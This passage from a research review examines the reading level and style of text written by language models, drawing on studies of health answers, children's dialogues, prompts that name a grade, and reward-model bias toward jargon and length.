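| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ban removed Markdown completely from the output of eleven of the twelve models and almost completely from that of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its effect on em dashes varied widely, perhaps because an em dash is ordinary punctuation and the prompt didn't mention it. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range.

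Freeburg then added "Do not use em dashes" to the prompt for four models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57. This instruction has only one meaning and a program could check it instantly, whereas a request for "sixth-grade" text is much less precise. GPT-5.4 also shows that a company can largely remove a habit from one generation of models to the next.

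Post-training doesn't always strengthen such habits. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 Markdown features and four em dashes in about 8,200 words, whereas the tuned version produced five Markdown features and no em dashes. Ten essays from each version is thin evidence, but this decrease contrasts with the increase in nominalizations that Reinhart and colleagues found after tuning.

Markdown can help readers find information. Em dashes are more likely to raise the reading level, because they often join two statements that could have been separate sentences, which lengthens the average sentence.

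### Conversations with children

The models that Nieth and colleagues tested had difficulty with conversation. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, October 2026) examined a harder case, conversations between children and adults. It used TinyDialogues, a dataset that other researchers had generated with GPT-4 by asking for dialogue suited to children aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. Because the prompts named an age, the dialogues don't show a purely default style, but they do show which parts of the style changed with the requested age and which did not.

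The vocabulary changed in roughly the right way. As the child's age rose, the words became more varied and less concrete, as they do in real transcripts. The shape of the utterances was badly off:

| Conversations | Fragments | Complex utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Real, toddlers up to age 3 | 46.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, age 2 | 30.0% | 51.3% |
| Real, children over 3 | 39.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4, age 5 | 5.0% | 66.2% |
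| Real, classrooms | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4, age 10 | 2.1% | 75.2% |
| Real, adults | 38.1% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4, age 15 | 1.2% | 83.1% |

Real people of every age speak in fragments, which have no predicate (like "more juice"), about a third of the time or more. GPT-4 almost stopped producing them once the child was five.

At age two, the invented children spoke in shorter utterances than real toddlers, while the adults talking to them were far too wordy. From age five, both spoke in longer utterances than any real group, including adults talking to each other, and grammatical errors became rare. Bunzeck and Padovani describe this as a shift towards the model's "home register" of written, complete sentences.

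The comparison is limited because classroom talk and adult conversations only approximate dialogue with children of 10 and 15, and GPT-4 is an old model. The problem seems fixable. In a small pilot, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that Bunzeck and Padovani had fine-tuned on real transcripts produced 39.4% fragments and 8.6% complex utterances, close to the figures for toddlers.

If the same pattern holds for explanations as for these dialogues, a parent who asks for a text for a five-year-old may get suitable words in sentences suited to an older reader, and a quick look at the vocabulary wouldn't reveal the problem.

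### The reading level of unprompted health answers

Three studies from the summer of 2026 measured what chatbots write when a patient asks a question. Researchers entered each question once in a new conversation, without requesting a reading level, and kept the first answer.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, asked 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure. Hang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, used 30 questions about cancer of the food pipe. The 32 questions in Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis*, concerned a childhood disease of the small blood vessels. Chen and colleagues reported medians,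 and the other two teams reported means:

| Study | Chatbot | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| | Copilot, Smart mode | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| | Perplexity, default model | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| Hang and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 Instant | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 13.7 | 26.0 |
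| | Doubao | 15.7 | 16.1 |
| Fei and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-5.6) | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| | DeepSeek | 13.6 | 29.2 |
| | Doubao | 14.1 | 25.3 |

Every figure is at university level. The gaps between chatbots are small and inconsistent. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had a higher reading grade than ChatGPT on cancer but a lower one on the childhood disease. For the childhood disease, the overall difference between platforms was not statistically significant.

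The Flesch-Kincaid grade and Reading Ease are both calculated from words per sentence and syllables per word, so having both scores makes it possible to separate the effect of long words from that of long sentences. For ChatGPT-5.5 Instant on cancer, the scores imply about 13 words per sentence and 2.03 syllables per word. Across the six chatbot averages from Hang and Fei and their colleagues, the estimates range from 13 to 20 words per sentence and from 1.89 to 2.03 syllables per word. These estimates are approximate, especially if the answers contained many bullet points.

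Sentences of that length are ordinary, so the high grades come mostly from the long words. If the chatbots had cut every sentence to ten words and kept the same vocabulary, the grades would still have been between 10.6 and 12.3, so splitting sentences can't bring these answers down to sixth grade.

Some of the long words are medical terms that a patient needs, such as "aldosterone". Others are ordinary nominalizations, such as "management" and "recommendation". Readability scores don't distinguish between the two. Suppose, hypothetically, that one word in ten in the answers about the childhood disease was a five-syllable medical term. Replacing those terms with words of average length for the rest of the text would lower the grade from about 14 to about 10. The medical terms would then explain about half of the distance to sixth grade, and the model's other wording and its sentences would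 explain the rest.

The topic clearly has some effect on reading level. Hang and colleagues found that answers about daily care were the easiest to read and answers about treatment the hardest. Chen and colleagues note that they had no matching leaflets from health organisations, so they can't tell whether the chatbots wrote more difficult text than the subject required. The urology leaflets that Othman and colleagues started with were at roughly grades nine to eleven, which suggests that medical writers can write below grade 14, though those leaflets covered other conditions.

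In the cancer study, a doctor and a senior nurse found the answers understandable despite their high reading grade level. They used a standard checklist for patient materials, and the median score for understandability was 80%, above the usual pass mark of 70%. However, neither rater was a patient, and both had more than ten years of experience with the disease. The median score for actionability, which covers whether a patient can tell what to do, was only 60%.

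### One direction, many styles

Language models commonly use longer words and grammar more typical of writing than of speech, but their styles also differ measurably from each other. Reinhart and colleagues trained a program to attribute texts to one of seven sources (six models and human authors), and it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were confusions between two sizes of the same model. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters on a map of stylistic similarity, although the study was about imitating human authors.

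Studies disagree on how much models from the same company share a style. Nieth and colleagues found that models from one family clustered together, whereas Milička and colleagues found that different models from one company usually did not. The samples may explain the conflict, since Nieth and colleagues compared sizes of the same open model, while Milička and colleagues compared several generations of commercial products.

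A single model can have more than one default style. Companies usually place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer GPT-4 models than to its own under a one-line prompt. Defaults can also change with updates, as the linguist Karolina Rudnicka notes in Scientific American. For example, GPT-5.4 uses fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1.

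The evidence indicates that most models tend to write in a more formal and noun-heavy way than people do, but it doesn't support one universal AI style. The default varies by model, product and register, and researchers can measure it for each combination. An instruction to write at a sixth-grade level therefore requires a bigger change in some cases than in others. For the health questions of summer 2026, the default answers were seven to ten grades above that level.

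## What happens when a prompt names a reading level

Two studies from 2023, *Flesch or Fumble?* by Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi and *Know Your Audience* by Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy, found that the chat models of that time largely failed to match requested reading levels. Naming a level has a stronger effect on later models. It usually moves the text in the right direction, often by several grades, but the text may stop short of the target or go well past it. The wording of the request also seems to matter a great deal.

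### Asking for a sixth-grade text

Naming a reading level worked especially well for patient guides to breast surgery. In *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, Sriram, Bajaj and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 4.0 for guides on six topics, such as mastectomy. They requested each guide five times without mentioning a level and five times with the added sentence "Write the guide like I am in sixth grade." The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 10.0 without that sentence and 5.8 with it. The middle half of the simplified guides scored between 5.4 and 6.4, so the model consistently came close to the requested level.

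Two reviewers scored every guide on DISCERN, a checklist for the quality of written health information that runs from 16 to 80. The median was 56.2 for the ordinary guides and 53.5 for the simplified ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 30 guides in each group, a small loss of quality could have gone undetected.

The median Flesch-Kincaid and Reading Ease scores imply that the ordinary guides averaged about 11 words per sentence and 1.81 syllables per word, and the simplified ones about 12 words and 1.43 syllables. If those estimates are right, the whole drop in reading level came from shorter words.

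How successful the request was depends on the formula:

| Formula | Ordinary guides | Sixth-grade guides |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| ARI | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| SMOG | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Gunning Fog | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Coleman-Liau | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Grade levels drop a lot on all five formulas, but the simplified guides are still at eleventh grade on Coleman-Liau. That formula counts letters, which may raise its scores for this topic in particular, since "breast" has six letters but only one syllable.

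In *Improving the Readability of Institutional Heart Failure–Related Patient Education Materials Using GPT-4*, King, Samaan and colleagues (2025) took 143 leaflets from the websites of ten leading American heart hospitals and gave each to GPT-4 with the request "Please explain the following in simpler terms." The median reading level fell from grade 10.3 to 7.3. A cardiologist who knew which version was which judged every rewrite as accurate as the original and 33 of them more comprehensive.

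The prompt named no reading level, so the result shows only what an ordinary request for simplicity achieves. Only 33 of GPT-4's 143 rewrites met the sixth-grade recommendation, compared with 13 of the originals. Here, too, GPT-4 shortened the words but not the sentences. The scores imply that the rewrites averaged about 1.39 syllables per word, slightly fewer than the breast surgery guides, but about 17 words per sentence, compared with 12 in the guides. The longer sentences explain why these leaflets ended up a grade and a half higher than the guides.

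King and colleagues also cite earlier successes with prompts that did name a level. In one, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite leaflets on a heart valve disease at a fifth-grade level, and the reading level fell from grade 9.2 to 5.9. Together with the urology leaflets that Othman and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite, these results suggest that models do respond to requests for simpler health information.

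### Too simple more often than too hard

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, ran a much larger test and reached a more critical conclusion. They asked 25 models to answer 533 of the public's questions about health, such as "How can I quit smoking?", at a fifth-grade level. Their targets were a score of 6 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale and zero words that appear in a medical dictionary.

To check the content, they gave each answer to another model, GPT-4o mini, which had to solve a multiple-choice question using only the information in that answer. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across four types of question for eight of the models:

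| Model | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Medical terms | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.8 to 4.5 | 2.4% to 4.3% | 62% to 78% |
| o4-mini | 3.1 to 4.7 | 2.2% to 3.9% | 81% to 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2.3% to 3.7% | 76% to 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 2.2% to 4.2% | 73% to 88% |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 to 5.6 | 2.3% to 3.7% | 74% to 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.9 to 6.8 | 2.5% to 3.7% | 77% to 87% |
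| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.7 to 9.4 | 2.5% to 4.0% | 81% to 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8 to 8.8 | 3.2% to 4.5% | 75% to 87% |

Qiu and colleagues' figures show that most of the 25 models they tested wrote below the grade 6 target, although their text says that most models struggled to hit the target and often wrote above it. Fifteen models were below grade 6 on all four types of question, six were above it on all four, and four were above it on some types and below it on others. Of the 12 proprietary models, ten were always below the target and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was always above it.

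The texts that came out too easy also missed by less than it appears. The target was grade 6, but a fifth-grade text should score about 5, so a model that followed the request exactly would have scored a grade below the target. GPT-4.1 scored 1.3 to 2.4 grades below the target, which is only 0.3 to 1.4 grades below 5.

The prompt apparently asked for more than a reading level. Three of the models also appear in a comparison of prompting and training methods, where their scores match those for a prompt that also requested simple sentences, words with few syllables, and an answer of about 63 tokens (fewer than 50 words). A model that followed all of these instructions could easily write below a fifth-grade level.

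With this prompt, the reading grade of Qwen2.5 7B's answers fell from 7.9–9.8 to 3.6–5.0, and its accuracy on questions seeking advice fell from 86% to 70%. The 50-word limit may have reduced accuracy more than the simpler language did, since it would cut information at any reading level. Across models, easier text was not necessarily less accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about four to six grades below Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was roughly as accurate.

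Medical vocabulary doesn't explain the difference between models either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 used almost the same share of medical terms, but Claude's text scored three to five grade levels higher. The difference must therefore have come mostly from Claude's nonmedical words and sentence length.

### Asking for harder text

A model could score well on all of these tests by writing every answer at about a fifth-grade level. Qiu and colleagues tested whether models can aim at different levels by asking four open models for answers at fifth-grade, middle-school, high-school and college level, with targets of grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek R1, and Qwen 3 30B with and without a reasoning mode.

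Requests for a higher reading level tended to produce harder text, but not reliably. The rank correlation between the requested and measured levels was between 0.34 and 0.57, where 1 would mean that harder requests always produced harder text. The average measured grade was below the target, and the gap grew as the requested level rose. The same models also tended to mistake high-school and college texts for easier ones.

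Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues found nearly the reverse at the upper end in a newer test, published in September 2026 in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*. The test was the baseline for a system that corrects text automatically. They asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash for passages of 300 or 600 words on four topics, such as marine ecosystems, at five levels of difficulty, each corresponding to a band of school grades. They measured the grade as the average of four formulas: Flesch-Kincaid, ARI, Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog.

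GPT-5 mini and Gemini each produced 12 texts out of 38 (31.6%) within the requested reading-level band, and Grok produced eight out of 38 (21.1%). The models missed the requested length by only 7% to 12% on average, but the system let them retry when a text was too long or too short. It didn't let them retry when a text missed the reading level.

Zhou and colleagues report how far each model's average was from the middle of the band. Adding those errors to the midpoints gives the approximate level of the texts:

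| Requested level | Target band, in grades | Models' average error | Approximate level of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 8 | 1.7 to 3.2 too easy | 4 to 5 |
| 2 | 8 to 10 | 1.7 to 3.2 too easy | 6 to 7 |
| 3 | 10 to 12 | 5.5 to 6.7 too hard | 17 to 18 |
| 4 | 12 to 14 | 8.6 to 11.6 too hard | 22 to 25 |
| 5 | 14 to 20 | 8.6 to 11.6 too hard | 26 to 29 |

The target rose by two grades between the second and third levels, but the texts rose by about ten. A text averaging 35 words per sentence and 2.3 syllables per word scores about grade 25 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, and is denser than the chatbots' unprompted health answers. The models seem to have treated the lower levels as requests for children's writing and the upper ones as requests for an exaggerated academic style, with almost nothing in between.

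### Why the two tests disagree

When prompts asked for an easy reading level, most commercial models in both tests wrote text that was too simple. When prompts asked for a hard one, the models in one test wrote below the requested level, while those in the other wrote above it by as much as 11.6 grades. The studies differ in at least five ways that could contribute to this disagreement.

The choice of readability formula explains only a little of the overshoot. The average of the four formulas that Zhou and colleagues used is about two grades higher than Flesch-Kincaid alone in the breast surgery guides, and about 1.4 grades higher in the heart-failure leaflets. A similar difference would account for perhaps two grades of the overshoot, and it would mean that the easy texts score even lower on Flesch-Kincaid.

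The choice of targets explains a little more. Qiu and colleagues' conversion table puts middle school at grades 6 to 9, high school at 9 to 12, and college at 12 to 15, so their targets of 9, 12 and 15 are the top of each range. A text at grade 10.5, the middle of the high-school range, would count as 1.5 grades too easy even though a teacher might consider it exactly right.

The tone they requested probably matters too. Their prompt told the model to answer "clearly and kindly" and in a "conversational tone" at every level, including college. Conversation tends to have shorter words and fewer nominalizations, so the requested tone conflicted with the request for more difficult text. Zhou and colleagues don't publish the wording of their prompt, so it is hard to judge whether it pushed the models toward harder text.

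The tasks and models also differed. A model is less likely to write like an academic in a short answer to "Is vaping actually bad for you?" than in a 600-word passage on climate adaptation. The models that fell short were open and mostly small, while those that overshot were newer commercial products.

The formula and the targets together can explain three or four grades, too few to turn a shortfall into an overshoot of nine or more grades. The rest must come from the prompt, the task or the models, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Running both prompts on the same models and questions would be an easy first step. Until then, neither result supports a general rule that models write too simply, or too densely, when a user asks for advanced text.

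### Describing a reader instead of a grade

People often describe the reader without naming a grade. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in *ELI-WHY*, using 13,392 "why" questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" They prompted models to act as an expert answering someone with an elementary-school education, a high-school education or a PhD. The prompts asked for a concise explanation and banned greetings and "ornamental words", because GPT-4 had tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" for the least educated readers. The ban removed a cue that could have made the simplest explanations easy to recognise without making them easier to understand.

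People taking the role of an educator read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions and decided which of the three groups each one suited. Three people rated each explanation, and their majority choice matched the intended group about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Raters placed most of the explanations at high-school level, regardless of the intended reader.

The researchers also collected explanations for 40 of the questions from the web. The elementary ones came from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, the high-school ones from blogs and general websites, and the graduate ones from journals and research papers. Raters matched 79% of these to the intended group. They could therefore tell the levels apart, so poor judgement alone does not explain their confusion about GPT-4's explanations. The figure is less useful as a measure of human writing ability, because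 the researchers chose existing texts from sources aimed at the right readers.

Readability scores for all the questions show how little the text changed. Joshi and colleagues report the average Reading Ease and sentence length, from which it is possible to estimate the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

| Model | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
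| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.8 | 12.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

When the prompt specified no reader, GPT-4 wrote at about grade 12.3. Mentioning an elementary education lowered that by only two grades. The elementary group represented readers with about four years of schooling, so even the best explanations for them were nearly six grades too hard.

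GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.6 sentences for the elementary group and 8.5 for the graduate group, and the share of words outside the 2,000 most common in English rose from 43% to 55%. But the average sentence length rose only from 18.4 words to 20.0, so even the elementary explanations had sentences suited to an experienced reader. Bunzeck and Padovani found a similar mismatch in GPT-4's dialogues with children.

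A model may answer at the level it associates with a question rather than the level the prompt names. When raters judged that an explanation meant for a high-school or graduate reader suited elementary school, the question was more likely to resemble those on the forum Explain Like I'm Five. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned to associate such questions with simple answers.

### What learners got from the explanations

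Because a text can suit a person's level and still teach them nothing, Joshi and colleagues ran another study in which people judged explanations for themselves. The participants were adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high-school or community-college education, and people with graduate degrees in physics or psychology.

Each participant saw an explanation at a random level and said whether it introduced a new concept. If it didn't, they moved up to a more advanced version. If it did, they said whether the concept connected to something they already knew, and moved down a level if it didn't. An explanation counted as informative only if it introduced a new concept that connected to something the participant already knew.

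On average, the explanations from the web were informative 20% more often, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. GPT-4 did worst with the most educated readers. For people with physics degrees, it produced an explanation that was both informative and written for their level on only 19% of questions.

This was a favourable test for GPT-4, because the researchers used only explanations that the earlier raters had matched to the right group. Evidently, readers did not always learn something from an explanation at the right level. But the participants only reported whether they had learned something, and nobody tested them. Those without a degree had also completed at least 1,000 online studies, so they had more practice at reading than many people with the same schooling.

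### Children's science questions

*EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) tested nine open models with up to 24 billion parameters, naming the student's grade in each prompt. The grades covered all 12 years of American schooling. A language model generated the benchmark's 47,734 science question-answer pairs from Wikipedia articles. Three model judges compared each open-ended answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10 on five qualities.

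On the open-ended questions, every model scored lowest for the youngest children and highest for the oldest. The figures for Mistral Small 24B, which did best on those questions, show the pattern:

| Grades | Judges' score for its answers | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Human score for the benchmark's own questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6.22 | 86.2% | 7.69 |
| 3 to 5 | 7.09 | 85.8% | 8.00 |
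| 6 to 8 | 7.70 | 80.5% | 8.14 |
| 9 to 12 | 8.38 | 86.3% | 8.86 |

The judges' scores combine correctness with suitability for the age group. They therefore can't establish that the model knew the science but couldn't explain it to a six-year-old, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was as good for the youngest grades as for the oldest. When Naeem and colleagues read a sample of 60 answers from three models, they found that Mistral's answers for young children used simple, suitable language. The main faults were invented facts and a tendency to go off topic.

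EduAdapt's own material was also weaker for young children. Three reviewers with experience in educational content scored the benchmark's questions and answers more than a point lower for grades 1 and 2 than for grades 9 to 12. A model's answer may lose marks unfairly if it differs from a mediocre reference. EduAdapt is therefore good evidence that these models gave young children worse answers, but only weak evidence that they wrote at the wrong reading level.

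### Letting the reader choose

Some designers avoid guessing the right level by generating several versions and letting the reader choose. The versions need to be in order of difficulty, but none has to match a particular grade. Panigrahi and August (2026) tested this idea in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* with a slider that switches between five versions of a scientific answer.

Sixteen people, most of them from research and science backgrounds, took part in the first test of the slider. Thirteen liked its flexibility, and 13 found that an ordinary chat interface gave answers of inconsistent difficulty. But ten wanted the five versions to be more distinct, and six said level one felt much like level two, and level four much like level five.

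The researchers then gave five model configurations 98 scientific questions with answers written by experts, and had them produce all five versions in response to a single prompt. In one test the versions ranged from a college student to a senior researcher, and in another from a child to an expert. Jargon was the share of words outside the Dale-Chall list, and information was the number of separate facts. The table gives the share of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps:

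| Model | Jargon, college student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Information, college student to senior researcher | Information, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% | 14% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 80% | 33% | 41% |

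In Panigrahi and August's best result for jargon, the model made no mistake at any of the four steps on 46% of questions. They summarise this as moving in the correct direction only 46% of the time, which makes the model sound worse than a coin toss. At individual steps, Claude with thinking increased the jargon in 77% to 99% of cases. They also describe GPT-5.1's 51% for information as close to chance, but five texts in random order would increase in information at all four steps less than 1% of the time.

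Models have trouble matching jargon to the reader mainly at the advanced levels. Every model almost always used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student, but GPT-5.1 used less for a senior researcher than for a postdoctoral researcher in more than 70% of cases. A human writer might not do much better, because postdoctoral and senior researchers can read the same paper. Models did better with a wider range of readers, which suggests that the choice of levels was part of the problem.

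Length changed much more reliably. In the test with college students and researchers, DeepSeek-V3.1 made the text longer at every step for 99% of questions. The added text sometimes explained a concept in everyday words, so a longer version could be easier to read. In those cases, a user who moved the slider up would get more to read but not a more technical answer.

### Which models the results cover

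The studies span almost three years of development, and each set the level in a different way:

| Study | Most recent models tested | Period of the models | How the prompt set the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | "Simpler terms", with no level |
| Joshi and colleagues, human ratings | GPT-4 | 2023 | The reader's schooling |
| Sriram and colleagues | ChatGPT 4.0 | Around January 2025 | A reader in sixth grade |
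| Naeem and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | Early 2025 | The student's grade |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Qwen 3 | 2025 | A school level, with a request for a conversational tone |
| Panigrahi and August | GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late 2025 | Five types of reader |
| Zhou and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash | Late 2025 | One of five levels of difficulty |

The newer models didn't consistently come closer to the target. Two studies that tested GPT-4 give a rough idea of how much the wording alone can matter. When Joshi and colleagues mentioned a reader with an elementary education, GPT-4 wrote at about grade 10. When Qiu and colleagues asked for fifth grade, and apparently also for short words and a short answer, it wrote at grades 4.1 to 4.9. The questions differed, and the version of GPT-4 may have too, but a gap of more than five grades is larger than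 most of the gaps between models in the same test. To get simple text, naming a grade and asking for short words probably works better than relying on a description of the reader.

None of these seven studies includes a model released in 2026. The unprompted health answers from the summer of 2026 came from newer models and were written at a higher grade level than ChatGPT's breast surgery guides, which were at grade 10 before anyone asked for sixth grade. A request for sixth grade would have to lower the newer answers about twice as far.

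## Why an instruction shifts the text but misses the level

Naming a reading level usually moves a text in the right direction, but the text still misses the level for at least five possible reasons. Training may reward dense writing, and the model may have no way to measure difficulty as it writes. An unusual instruction may disrupt the habits that normally produce a full answer. The model may write for the reader it infers from the question, or the subject may need long words. Several of these could affect the same answer.

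Any explanation also has to account for both text that is too hard and text that is too easy. Most of the commercial models that Qiu and colleagues tested wrote below the fifth-grade target, so a cause that only makes text harder can't fully explain the misses.

### Training that rewards dense writing

Preference training could teach an assistant to write densely without anyone intending it. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a standard formula turns the gap between its two scores into a probability:

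Probability that answer A is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that people chose get high probabilities.

When the reward model's scores guide the assistant's training, nobody compares the new answers by hand, so the assistant also learns the reward model's mistakes. Suppose two answers about strep throat are equally good, but the one with "pharyngitis" scores slightly higher than the one with "sore throat". The gap hardly matters in one comparison, but over many thousands of updates it could teach the assistant to write "pharyngitis".

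Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes of this kind in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer with technical jargon, and then rewrote the jargon version in everyday words. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so that any side effect of rewriting would be present in both. They built similar pairs for length, vagueness, list formatting and flattery.

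In one example, the plain sentence "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" scores about grade 8 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, while the jargon version, in which exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", scores about grade 30.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on one public collection of preferences:

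| Version with more | Chosen by reward models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |

The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the vagueness pairs and more than half of the jargon pairs. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness.

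People rejected the jargon version about four times in five, but the reward models chose the plain version only slightly more often than the jargon. On these pairs, the reward models agreed with people no more often than a coin toss would. An assistant that learned from their scores would therefore lose almost no reward by using words that readers dislike.

The training data may explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human preferences used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with detail or expertise that people value, and a reward model can easily learn to score jargon itself highly.

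The fault was also easy to reduce. The researchers gave the reward models 1,500 extra pairs in which the wordy, vague or jargon-filled answer was always the worse of the two. The models then chose jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate, and lost about 0.9% on a standard test of overall quality.

However, nobody trained an assistant on either set of scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fault affects what users read. The questions also didn't include a request for plain language. A reward model processes the request together with the answer, so it might score simple wording higher when the user has asked for it.

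Length bias has a longer history, but the recent evidence is mixed. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but it often chose the longer answer even when they had preferred the shorter one.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges on 50 pairs. Each pair had an answer and a padded version almost three times as long, with no new facts. The table shows how many more of the 50 verdicts went to the longer answer than to the shorter one, so a minus sign means that the shorter one won more often:

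| Judge | Lead of the longer answer, in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 |
| GPT-4o | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +22 |

Claude's preference for concise answers is small enough to be chance, but the contrast with Llama and Gemini Pro is much too large to be. Claude was not simply choosing the shorter answer, either. When Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

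Reward models have changed too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. Some correct answers were about 170 words long, and padded versions of them were about 480. An older reward model scored the concise correct answer above a wrong one no more often than chance, but did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did the opposite, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

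Length is a poor measure of reading level, because a long answer can have short, easy sentences. The jargon result is more relevant, but it comes from four reward models trained on the same data. If it holds more widely, it would help explain why a noun-heavy style is common after post-training. It can't explain why models so often write at grade 3 or 4 when asked for fifth-grade text.

### Writing without a gauge

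A reading grade is calculated from a finished text, but a model writes one token at a time. Suppose an answer opens with 50 words in five sentences, with 75 syllables, which puts it at grade 6. The next 50 words make up three sentences and have 85 syllables. On their own they would be at about grade 11, and they raise the whole answer to grade 8.2. To return to grade 6 with another 50 words in five sentences, the model would have to average about 1.15 syllables per word, so nearly every word could have only one syllable.

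A model doesn't keep this tally during ordinary text generation, and its tokens are pieces of spelling that often don't line up with syllables. A model with a reasoning mode could in principle write a draft and count, but reasoning doesn't always help. When Qiu and colleagues told models to reason step by step before answering, the answers were harder to read than those produced by a plain request for simple text. For BioMistral 7B, a medical model, the average reading grade of answers to advice questions rose from 6.2 to 7.5.

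The lack of a syllable count can't fully explain why models miss the level, though. Children's authors don't count syllables either, and many write at a consistent level because they have learned what it sounds like. A model could do the same if it had learned to reliably connect "sixth grade" with the features of sixth-grade text.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models can recognise reading levels. They sorted model-written health answers into elementary, middle-school, high-school and college groups by Flesch-Kincaid grade, sampled 200 from each, and asked four open models to name each text's group. Accuracy was highest for middle-school texts and moderate for elementary ones. It fell sharply for high-school and college texts, which the models tended to place too low.

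In a second test, the models had to judge how much medical knowledge a question required. GPT-4o had written two harder variants of each original question. All four models were poor at recognising the hardest variants, but their results on the other questions differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well on the middle variants but badly on the original questions, while the reasoning version of Qwen 3 did very well on the originals.

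There are three reasons for caution about the recognition result:

- The correct label came from a formula. A friendly answer about cholesterol drugs can reach a college grade because of a few long names, and a person might also call it a high-school text. In Belem and colleagues' comparison, a larger Llama model agreed with human ratings better than the formula did.
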